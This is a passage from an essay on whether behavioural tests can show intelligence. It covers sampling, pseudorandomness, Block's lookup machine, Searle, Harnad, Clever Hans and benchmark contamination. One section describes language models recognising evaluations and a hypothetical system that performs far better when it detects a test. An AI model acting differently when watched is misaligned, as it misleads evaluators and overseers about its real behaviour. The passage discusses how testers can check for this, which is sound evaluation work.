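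A random sample can also miss rare failures. If a system fails on 1% of the pool, a test of 300 questions will include none of those failures about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Only one of the 2^100 possible sequences of 100 presses turns the combination-lock box red, and no sample anyone could draw is likely to include it. Shieber's argument is compatible with Moore's theorem because a large random sample is excellent evidence that the lock box nearly always flashes green, but can't show that it always does.

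### Systems that recognise tests

The sampling argument assumes that a system responds to a question in a test as it would in ordinary use. For several years up to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that violated the corresponding assumption about cars. Their software detected the standard laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, but turned them down on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on roads. Someone could therefore have said correctly that these cars passed every official test for being clean but were not clean, and could have proved it with such road measurements.

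The same thing could happen with a question-answering system. Suppose it answers 95% of questions correctly when it detects a test and 30% otherwise. A tester who asks it 1,000 random questions under test conditions will see a score near 95%, and the formula will give a risk of a false pass below 1 in 10^27. That figure is correct only for questions asked under test conditions, because the tester chose the questions at random but didn't vary the circumstances, which affect the system's accuracy.

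Today's language models can often detect tests. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that notices a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so this finding doesn't show that test scores are misleading, but it does mean testers have to check whether behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. They can try taking questions from real use and removing anything that marks them as a test, or examining what happens inside the model when it detects one.

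Testers can also spoil a sample. If a tester keeps to a line of conversation that the system's programmers have prepared for, the transcript will look convincing to everyone else. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Leaked test questions have a similar effect. The evidence depends on the questions being random and secret, and only the person who chose them knows whether they were. Shieber therefore says that you can be sure a demonstration is honest only if you ask the questions yourself. A reviewer pointed out that readers of any scientific paper are in the same position. Shieber replied that readers trust the publishing system because other scientists fail to reproduce incorrect results and sometimes expose faked ones. That is also a good reason to trust test results, as long as other people can repeat the test with fresh questions.

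### A million bits from 128

In the examples so far, a tester could expose the difference with more tests or more realistic ones. In other cases, a decisive test exists but takes more computing power than anyone has. Computer scientists have an exact theory of this for random numbers.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. It tosses no coins of its own, so the same seed always gives the same output. A distinguisher is a test D that takes a long string and answers either "random" or "generated". The distinguisher's advantage measures how much its answers depend on which kind of string it gets:

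Adv(D) = | P(D answers "random" for a truly random string) − P(D answers "random" for an output of G) |

The second probability is for a randomly chosen seed. A test that ignores the string has an advantage of 0, and a test that is always right has an advantage of 1. G is pseudorandom if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, such as its cube. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually falls below one divided by any such power as seeds get longer.

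Take a seed of 128 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and stretch it to a million bits. There are 2^128 possible seeds, about 3.4 × 10^38, so G can produce at most that many strings. But there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, a number with 301,030 digits. The chance that a truly random string is one that G could have produced is therefore at most

2^128 / 2^1,000,000 = 2^(−999,872).

This makes an almost perfect test possible. The tester runs G on every seed and answers "generated" if any output matches the string. But a computer that tried 10^18 seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

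Whether a quick test exists depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random strings. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, says that cryptographers only suspect that the problems they rely on are hard, and that somebody could find a fast way to solve one tomorrow.

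The theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so it guarantees nothing about 128-bit seeds in particular. For that length, engineers rely on specific designs such as AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. With the seed as the key, encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 128 bits at a time, and 7,813 encryptions are enough for a million bits. These bits are very slightly too regular, because AES never turns two different numbers into the same block, while a random string might contain the same block twice. The chance of such a repeat in a random string of this length is only about 1 in 10^31, so a test that looks for repeats has an advantage too small to be useful. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had improved on earlier attacks against a weakened AES-128 with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break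 symmetric crypto*, judged this no threat to the full cipher.

So if one-way functions exist, a string can pass every feasible test for randomness without being random, and a person can know that it isn't. The woman who ran the generator knows because she produced the string. She can also convince a colleague by giving him the seed. He runs G on the seed, which takes a fraction of a second, and compares the result with the string. A truly random string would almost certainly have no matching seed, so a match is overwhelming evidence that the string isn't random. Without the seed, he could not have found this out by studying the string.

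### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People believe that certain problems are hard mainly because many able researchers have failed to find a fast method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a famous conjecture with that kind of support, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The ETH said that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed constant c greater than 0. Cleverer methods could reduce the exponent, but never below cn.

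OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a method that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows only as a power of the puzzle's size, the number of steps is 2 raised to an exponent of at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

This exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the ratio eventually drops below any constant c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

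The exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input reaches 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the new method saves no time on any real one.

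The refutation matters in theory for pseudorandom generators, because a tester can turn the question "Does any seed produce this string?" into a 3-SAT puzzle. The puzzle needs variables for the seed's bits and for the intermediate steps of G. If G is so simple that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the seed's length, the number of variables does too. For long enough seeds, the new method then finds the seed in fewer than 2^(cs) steps, where s is the seed's length and c is any constant above 0. Before October 2026, a designer could have hoped that breaking such a simple generator would always take exponential time, but the new method rules that out.

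Most generators are more complicated, and their puzzles have many more variables than the seed has bits, so the new method may be slower than trying every seed. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new method doesn't help, and the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities.

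The refutation also does not disprove the assumption about one-way functions, because an efficient test must run in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length, and the new method's running time grows faster than any such power. Many other problems have been proved hard on the condition that ETH is true. Those proofs no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard, but, as Fortnow notes, the problems may still be hard.

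Still, ETH had lasted 27 years only because nobody had found a faster method. The evidence for one-way functions is also a record of failed attempts, although it covers many more problems, and those problems need to be hard only in a weaker sense. It is good evidence, but a careful person would trust it a little less after October 2026.

### Mitropolsky's imitation ordering

*What is Intelligence? Or "Distinguishability is All You Need"* (Mitropolsky, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion from pseudorandomness. Mitropolsky writes that two situations that appear the same "by any means whatsoever" are "one and the same", and he uses this idea to rank agents by intelligence.

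In Mitropolsky's experiment, agent B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or agent A, which has been instructed to pass itself off as B. At the end, B guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B, if B guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, for some small ε. Equivalently, B's advantage as a distinguisher is at most 2ε. Mitropolsky argues that if A can imitate B this well, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell.

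He says that pseudorandom numbers are "as good as random" for any later task, which is right for efficient tasks. If a weather simulation made noticeably worse forecasts with generated numbers than with random ones, running it and checking the forecasts would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and by definition there isn't one. But generated strings are different from random ones. A computer can store a generated million-bit string as a 128-bit seed and a short program, while hardly any random string can be shortened. Anyone who has the seed can also predict every bit, so if a lottery drew its numbers this way, an employee with the seed could win every week while the players saw nothing wrong. Pseudorandomness shows that two things can be interchangeable for observers with limited means, but Mitropolsky needs the much stronger premise that nobody could tell them apart by any means.

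One of his examples from physics has the same weakness. Einstein reasoned that a person in a closed container can't tell whether it is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through space. Strictly, this is true only if the container is very small or the instruments are imprecise. Two balls dropped 10 metres apart down a 100-metre shaft on Earth end up about 0.16 millimetres closer together, because each falls towards the planet's centre. In an accelerating rocket, they would stay 10 metres apart.

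How well the ordering measures intelligence depends heavily on how good a judge B is. If B decides by tossing a coin, every agent ranks at least as high as B, including a program that never replies. The ordering can also place an able agent too low. Suppose every copy of B contains the same secret key, and B tests its partner by asking it to encrypt a random number with that key. Another copy of B will answer correctly, but if the cipher is secure, an agent without the key will fail, however clever it is. Mitropolsky suggests that A might be allowed to question a copy of B as part of the experiment, but doing so beforehand wouldn't help, because earlier answers don't reveal how to encrypt a new number. He also says that any two agents are comparable, but two agents with different keys would be a counterexample, since neither could pass as the other.

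Treating things that nobody can tell apart as the same raises a further difficulty. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but this doesn't hold for being hard to tell apart. In a long row of colour patches, each patch can look exactly like its neighbours while the two ends are plainly different colours. In Mitropolsky's ordering, the judge also changes, so A might fool B, and B might fool C, but C might notice something about A that B overlooked.

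Mitropolsky recognises the problem and proves that the ordering carries over from A and B to A and C for a special class of agents. As judges, these agents sometimes ask their partners to imitate other members of the class, and they can consult a fresh copy of themselves. When imitating, they respond to such a request the same way whatever came before it. In the proof, B asks its partner to imitate C. If the partner is A, its imitation of C must look to B like B's own, or B would catch it. B can also show the conversation to a fresh copy of itself that is imitating C. If C could tell A's imitation from B's, this copy would react differently to the two, and B would notice. Mitropolsky admits that this part of the argument is informal, because it shows only that B could do this, while the theorem requires B to do it reasonably often.

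Even when two of these agents tie in the ordering, that shows only that each can pass as the other when the other is the judge. A judge with more computing power, or one who could read their programs, might still tell them apart.

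## When the behaviour is the same but the inner process differs

Reading a program's code can reveal a difference that no amount of testing its outputs would. Suppose three programs sort the list 5, 2, 8, 3. The first splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The second takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already sorted. The third looks up the answer instead of sorting the list. Its programmer knew that users would enter only lists of four digits, and stored the sorted version of all 10,000. All three programs print 2, 3, 5, 8, and they give the same output as each other for every other list of four digits, so they are behaviourally equivalent for those inputs.

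Whether a program sorts correctly depends only on its outputs. If one of the three does, they all do. It would be a contradiction to say that a program gives the right answer for every list but doesn't really sort correctly. Sorting by merging is another matter, because only the first program does it. Write f_A for the function that pairs system A's inputs with its outputs. Then P is an *input-output property* if, for any systems A and B,

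f_A = f_B implies that A has P if and only if B has P.

A *process property*, such as sorting by merging, depends on the steps between input and output. Behaviourally equivalent systems have the same input-output properties by definition, but their process properties can differ. So a program can give every answer a merging program would give without merging, and someone can prove this by showing its code.

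Timing can also reveal which process a program uses, unless someone has disguised it. Sorting a million shuffled numbers takes about 20 million comparisons by merging and about 250 billion by insertion, but a programmer can add delays to the faster program until the timings match.

If intelligence is like sorting correctly, nothing can pass all behavioural tests for it and lack it. If it is like merging, something could.

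### Block's lookup machine

Block strengthened the view that intelligence consists in behaviour alone before trying to refute it. He replaced passing the Turing test with a disposition to pass it, to deal with cases like the broken keyboard. He then removed the human judge, because judges can be prejudiced or gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and printed "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how easily a machine fools people. He required sensible replies instead of a judge's approval, and granted for the sake of argument that a behaviourist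 could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

Block's final version defines conversational intelligence as a capacity rather than a disposition, because a paralysed person, or a clever one playing stupid, isn't disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to. The capacity is to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", which includes everything a tester might have typed as well as what the tester did type.

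Block then described a machine that meets this definition but, he thought, has no intelligence at all. A person can type only a finite number of different things in an hour. In his thought experiment, a vast team of programmers stores one sensible reply to every remark with which a tester could open the conversation, then one to every remark that could follow each reply, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The result is a tree with a branch for each thing the tester could type. The machine finds the tester's remark among the branches at its current position, prints the stored reply, and moves along that branch to wait for the next remark.

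McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the programmers would have to store response times as well as answers. A program imitating Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If it printed both answers after the same delay, a judge could tell it was a machine.

The tree is enormous even if the tester has little to choose from. With 1,000 possible remarks a turn and 30 turns, the number of branches from start to finish is

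1,000^30 = (10^3)^30 = 10^90.

The replies don't add to this number, because the programmers store only one at each position. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so the machine would need to store ten billion branches on every atom. Real testers can choose from far more inputs. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 for an hour's conversation, assuming 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in the hour. McDermott allows up to 500 characters a turn and counts about 10^367 possible inputs. Over 50 turns that makes about 10^18,350 branches, although he gives the figure as 10^17,500.

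Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun and stored it. He allows that a designed machine that could learn and solve problems might make jokes that had never occurred to its designers, and the intelligence would then be its own. But he would call the first machine unintelligent even if it had come together by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because it processes information in such an elementary way. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

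### Grandmasters and Martians

Block argues that adding a condition about what happens inside doesn't give "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is a chess player called Jones, who takes on two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. Jones moves second against one grandmaster and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, carries the second's reply back to the first, and does the same throughout, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. People who find this out stop thinking Jones is a genius, without changing the meaning of any word. Block says our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. He adds that, on Putnam's account, the same is true of words such as "gold".

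The Jones example is not enough to support Block's claim, however. Jones would do badly if he had to play one grandmaster at a time, so a further behavioural test would expose him. A behaviourist can accept that performance misleads when the tests are incomplete. Block claims that it can mislead even when the tests are complete, and to support this he has to rely on the reader's judgement about the lookup machine itself.

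Another worry is that a condition on inner workings would be unfair to minds unlike ours. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as people do, and psychologists then discover that Martian thinking works quite differently from ours. For example, one species might draw conclusions directly from sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says that denying the Martians intelligence on these grounds would be "crude human chauvinism". His view avoids this because it rules out certain processes without requiring any particular one.

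He can't say exactly which processes qualify. He writes that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to someone who hears a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, and who can reject it without having a better one.

Block bases his claim that the machine lacks intelligence on knowledge of its internal information processing, not on faith, and anyone who doubts his description can open the machine and look. If they find a program that learns and reasons instead of a stored tree, Block's argument no longer applies to that machine. Agüera y Arcas's warning therefore applies to Block only if "every test" includes such an inspection, but then the machine hasn't passed every test. Someone who has only talked to the machine can coherently suggest that it looks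 up its replies, but the conversation gives them no reason to think so.

Even someone who inspects the machine learns only how it produces its replies, not whether producing them that way counts as thinking. Some of Block's critics disagree with him about whether it does.

### Shieber's physical limit

According to Shieber, conversation can rule out a lookup machine if we also know some physics. A long enough random test makes it very probable that a system would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs, including those that nobody tried. A machine that works by lookup needs a stored reply for each of them. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because letters are partly predictable from the ones before, so there are about 2^n likely ways to fill n characters. Covering even half of them takes 2^(n−1) entries. A machine with room for S bits therefore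 runs out of stored replies when the tester's input reaches a length of about

n = log₂ S characters.

Recent work in physics puts the information capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 399, so a lookup machine as big as the universe would fail after 400 characters, which is 80 words, or 24 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute. Shieber's main calculation in 2007 used a much larger capacity of 10^200 bits and still gave a limit of less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the machine would fail within four minutes.

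If a system keeps replying sensibly for longer than a store of ready-made replies could cover, it must be producing its replies in a way that needs less storage. The tester has then learnt something about its internal process without looking inside. Similarly, a laptop that sorts a million shuffled numbers in a tenth of a second can't be making 250 billion comparisons.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit by taking account of the speed of light. In a 27-second test, a reply stored more than 27 light-seconds away can't arrive in time, so the result no longer depends on the size of the universe. In his most generous estimates, he allows one bit in every cube about 10^(−35) metres across, the smallest scale at which current physics gives distance a clear meaning.

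| Storage available to the machine | Longest test it can pass |
|---|---|
| One bit per smallest cube, throughout the universe | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but only within reach of a light signal | 27 seconds |
| The limit from theories of gravity, which depends on surface area | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

No one would call a chat of that length a Turing test, so Shieber concludes that no lookup machine could pass one.

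McDermott's calculation applies only to machines with a separate entry for every conversation. Block suggested a hybrid, with fewer stored trees and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, but McDermott doubts that tricks would help much. If a tester says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is, a pure lookup machine needs a separate tree for every name he might have given. A programmer can save space by adding a slot for the name, but the machine then keeps track of something during the conversation. A programmer who added enough such devices to pass the test would be doing serious AI research. A real system might also store some answers and work out others, and only experiments on that system can show how much it does of each.

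Shieber also needs the premise that a system with the right abilities and economical storage is intelligent. Block described a possible counterexample, a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It needs no growing tree, because it solves the same equations over and over, but Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent. He said the same of a computer that imitates you by simulating your nerve cells or your psychology, though he later told Shieber that what he had written about such simulations went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and allows that another argument against the test might succeed.

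### Whether an impossible machine can refute a definition

Block had anticipated the complaint about size, and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Suppose that every animal with a heart also has kidneys, because it couldn't survive without them. It would still be wrong to define "having a heart" as "having kidneys", because we can imagine an animal with a heart and no kidneys. But a vet who hears a heartbeat can still safely conclude that her patient has kidneys, since the imaginary animal doesn't weaken her evidence.

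The lookup machine example works the same way. If the machine would be unintelligent, then intelligence isn't the same thing as the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not anyone could build the machine. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceptually possible and that Block is "right in principle", but defends the vet's kind of inference, from a long and successful test to the conclusion that the system isn't looking up its replies.

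Shieber's limit supports Agüera y Arcas's warning about what a scientist could be justified in believing, because physics counts against the suspicion that a system that passed a long test was a lookup machine. But Agüera y Arcas also says that imitation is the real thing, which is a claim about what intelligence is. Block's machine is a counterexample to that claim unless "imitation" covers the inner process too.

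Block also argued that the machine might be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, he wrote, the whole tree might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the limit from theories of gravity holds however finely matter can be divided.

Another objection is that the machine isn't behaviourally equivalent to a person, because it runs out of responses after an hour. Block answers that people run out too. Few could keep going for 90 years, and programmers could in principle store enough responses for a human lifetime. A defender of behaviourism might say that people would continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or died. Block welcomes this reply because it appeals to the mechanisms inside people, not just their behaviour.

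### Ben-Yami, McDermott and Pelczar

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". If he is right, Block hasn't described two systems with the same behaviour and different minds. But it is hard to find a fault that better programming wouldn't remove. The machine can't discuss this morning's news, for example, but neither could an intelligent castaway, and Block's programmers could choose to imitate one. Block also extends the example to a robot with stored responses to everything it might see, hear or touch, so a critic can't object merely that the machine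 never connects its words with things.

McDermott argues that the machine might be intelligent after all. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and assumes that it thinks. Programmers sometimes make code faster by unrolling a loop, which means writing a step out three times instead of telling the computer to repeat it three times. If the program will run for only an hour, a programmer could in principle keep making changes like this until only instructions of the form "if the tester has typed this, print that" remain. The result is a lookup machine. McDermott asks when the intelligence disappeared, since every change preserved the program's behaviour and none looks like the removal of a mind.

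The sorting programs show why this isn't decisive. A programmer could turn the merging program into the stored list of 10,000 answers by a similar series of changes. The finished program doesn't merge anything, even if nobody can say which change ended the merging. If thinking is a process property, it could disappear just as gradually. The programmer's tools would also have to run Aunt Bertha's program on every possible conversation to write down her finished replies, and any thinking behind those replies could have happened then.

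McDermott's stronger point is that almost any complex program that runs for an hour never returns to an earlier state, so a diagram of everything it could do is a tree, like the one for Block's machine. The diagram doesn't show whether the program fetches its replies or works them out by reasoning. To confirm Block's verdict, an inspector therefore has to examine how the machine gets from one position in the tree to the next.

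Pelczar makes a more sweeping challenge in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He argues that a brain's internal wiring makes no difference to what it believes or how intelligent it is. He imagines replacing your brain with a computer that runs a gigantic Excel workbook. Each sheet lists every pattern of signals that could arrive from your senses and, for each one, the signals to send to your muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. Which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened so far, so the workbook can respond differently to the same sight on different days, as you do when you learn. Pelczar holds that it would have all your beliefs and intelligence.

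One of Pelczar's arguments starts from our view that beliefs and desires directly produce the behaviour we take as evidence of them. The way a brain's outgoing signals depend on its incoming ones directly produces that behaviour, so he identifies beliefs and desires with features of that dependence. His other argument is about evolution. Natural selection shaped brains to make bodies respond usefully to the world, and the wiring mattered mainly as a means to that. Since selection also shaped brains to think, he concludes that thinking is part of the pattern of response.

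Both arguments assume that "thinking" names the result and not the way brains achieve it. Customers choose a sorting program because it sorts, and they care about merging only as a means, but this doesn't make merging an input-output property. Pelczar accepts that an opponent can resist here, and he asks why we should care about the wiring. To the complaint that the workbook wastes resources, he replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a workable temperature, but both still regulate their temperature. To the complaint that someone prepared all the responses in advance, he replies by imagining a demon who listed every possible state of Pelczar's brain in a notebook before Pelczar was born, and who now consults it to move his brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks he would still have a mind.

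These replies show that neither waste nor advance preparation rules out a mind. Block objects that the machine never works anything out, and a reader who agrees can say that the demon did the work in Pelczar's story. Block and Pelczar could watch the workbook run, agree about every step, and still disagree about whether it thinks. More inspection wouldn't settle that, because they disagree about which property the word "thinking" refers to.

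### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes an argument that looks similar but has a much broader conclusion. Searle imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He finds the shapes in the rule book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running the same rules as a program does nothing that he isn't doing, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

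Block's verdict depends on which program the inspector finds, and he thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle would reach the same verdict whatever program was in the rule book. It could be Aunt Bertha's tree translated into Chinese, or a simulation of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he would still follow it without understanding Chinese.

Shieber calls Searle's premise, that merely manipulating symbols can't produce intelligence, "an article of faith". That is a little harsh, because the Chinese room is meant as an argument for it. Searle also allows for evidence other than behaviour, since he thought that brains produce understanding through their biological powers and that a machine with the same powers would understand too. But he never identified those powers, so someone examining a machine's material wouldn't know what to look for.

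The best-known answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that he is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. McDermott makes the related criticism that people pick out one part of a computer, imagine a person doing its job, and then assume that the computer understands only what that person would. Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorises the rule book and works outdoors. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

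A defender of the systems reply can say that the man who has memorised the rules has two minds in one body. Pelczar says something similar about a case in which your brain serves as the inner wiring of a larger system that behaves like the actor Jackie Chan. He counts two agents, one with your beliefs and one that knows Chinese. If you asked Searle's man in English what a Chinese sentence meant, he would say he had no idea, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a perfect explanation. His ignorance therefore doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but the systems reply doesn't prove that something does, and anyone who thinks something does needs evidence about what the program is doing.

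### Harnad's hierarchy of tests

Searle's argument persuaded Stevan Harnad that testers should ask for more than conversation. His series of tests runs from a lifetime of letters (T2), through everything a person can do with a body (T3), to internal function (T4) and a complete physical match (T5). In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he adds a lower level, t1, for "toy" models that do only part of what a person does, such as playing chess. He orders the levels by how much freedom they leave a designer. More designs can play chess than can do everything a person does, so systems that pass a harder test have less room to differ inside. Harnad recommends T3 because he thinks that Searle has a counterexample to T2 and that T4 and T5 demand an arbitrary amount of detail.

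In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) points out that exchanging letters doesn't test everything a person can do, since a computer pen-pal couldn't tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter. He also argues that indistinguishability is a scientific criterion, and that fooling a few judges for five minutes measures nothing of interest. In his view, the aim is to build a machine that really has all of a person's abilities, for a lifetime and before any judge, just as the aim of aircraft design was to build a machine that really flies. Once we can't tell the machine from a person, he says, we have no basis for claiming that one has a property the other lacks.

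That is close to Agüera y Arcas's warning, but Harnad doesn't conclude that imitation is the real thing. He holds that no test can guarantee that a system has a mind, because the only way to know for certain is to be that system. On his view, a critic who denies that an indistinguishable system has a mind has no evidence for the denial but could still be right.

Block's lookup robot would pass T3 if it could exist, so the harder test doesn't remove his objection to the definition, but it does make Shieber's practical reply far stronger. Block imagines Martian eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of only 20 by 20 dots allows 2^400 pictures, or about 2.6 × 10^120. A lookup robot would need a branch for every picture a tester might hold up, so preparing it for even one small picture could require more storage than the universe has.

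Harnad leaves open whether more than one kind of design could pass T3, and whether scientists would then need T4 to pick out the one with a mind. He guesses they wouldn't, because natural selection could act on minds only through performance. If he is wrong, T4 would be a poor way to choose, since it requires the same internal function as a human being and so would reject Block's Martians along with the lookup robot. To tell those two apart, an inspector would have to find out whether a system works out its responses, without requiring it to do so the way people do.

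## Experiments that separate a real ability from its appearance in AI models

Nobody can build Block's lookup machine, so researchers who doubt that a real system has an ability have to suggest what else it might be doing. They then need a test on which that other process and the real ability would give different results. Psychologists still teach this method with the story of a horse called Clever Hans.

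### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds in Berlin came to see Hans, a horse whose owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. People asked Hans questions and he tapped out the answers with a hoof. He seemed able to add fractions, read German and tell the time. A commission that included a zoo director, a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf watched him and found no trickery. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

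Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans got his answers by reading people. A horse that could add and a horse that could read people would both tap correctly as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, so Pfungst changed those conditions. In one test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear for him to add, so that neither man knew the sum. In other tests, Hans wore blinkers, or the questioner held up a card without looking at it. Hans got most answers right when the questioner knew them, and fewer than one in ten when the questioner didn't.

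Pfungst then found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Most of them didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst could start the tapping without asking a question by bending forward.

If Hans had added the whispered numbers correctly, Pfungst's suspicion would have been wrong. Hans had passed the earlier tests, and the one that exposed him was also a behavioural test that anybody could have run. The signal he was responding to also explained his earlier success, which his failures alone didn't.

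### Memorised test questions

A language model may score well on a test because its training text included the questions and answers. To check for this, testers can write new questions of the same kind. The model should score about as well on these if it can do the problems, and worse if it was remembering the answers.

GSM8K, published in 2021, is a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested models on newly written questions like those in GSM8K. Some families of models lost several percentage points, while the leading models did about as well as on the old questions. The same test therefore counted against some models and in favour of others. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who cite the study in *Measuring what Matters*, describe the drop in scores as significant and think leaked questions are the likely reason.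 In another 2024 study, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed details in the original GSM8K problems, such as the numbers, which also lowered some models' scores.

Examinations that change every year give a rougher check. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. They suggest that the older questions may have been in the training data. That is a reasonable guess, but each year's edition has only 30 questions, so a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of three questions.

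Testers can also alter a question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In a standard test of whether someone can work out what other people believe, a box contains one thing but its label names another, and the correct answer is that a newcomer who reads the label will believe it. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories made GPT-3.5 fail, often by giving the answer to the original story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one story, a shoe box holds toys and its label says it holds shoes, but Jake wrote the label himself, so he should not believe it. These models failed completely on only two of the modifications.

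Memorised answers can't explain everything that newer models do. When an internal Claude model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, there was no published refutation for it to remember. But that doesn't show that the model's score on any particular old test is free of memorised answers.

The size of a model limits how much it can have memorised. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro says that the roughly 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes. He puts its training text at a conservative 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times the size of the model. Ordinary compression wouldn't close the gap. Computers usually store a character in eight bits, so at Shieber's figure of one bit of information per character, perfect compression would shrink the text about eightfold, to between 500 and 1,900 gigabytes, which is still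 3.6 to 13 times the size of the model.

Like Shieber's argument about lookup machines, this argument uses a physical fact to rule out an internal process. It rules out a model that stores its whole training text, though it would have failed if the model had been larger than the compressed text. It does not rule out a model that stores the answers to one test, since the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and their solutions take up about a megabyte, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's size. Gilestro accepts that models memorise particular test items. He also notes that compression doesn't require understanding, since a program can make zip files without understanding their contents.

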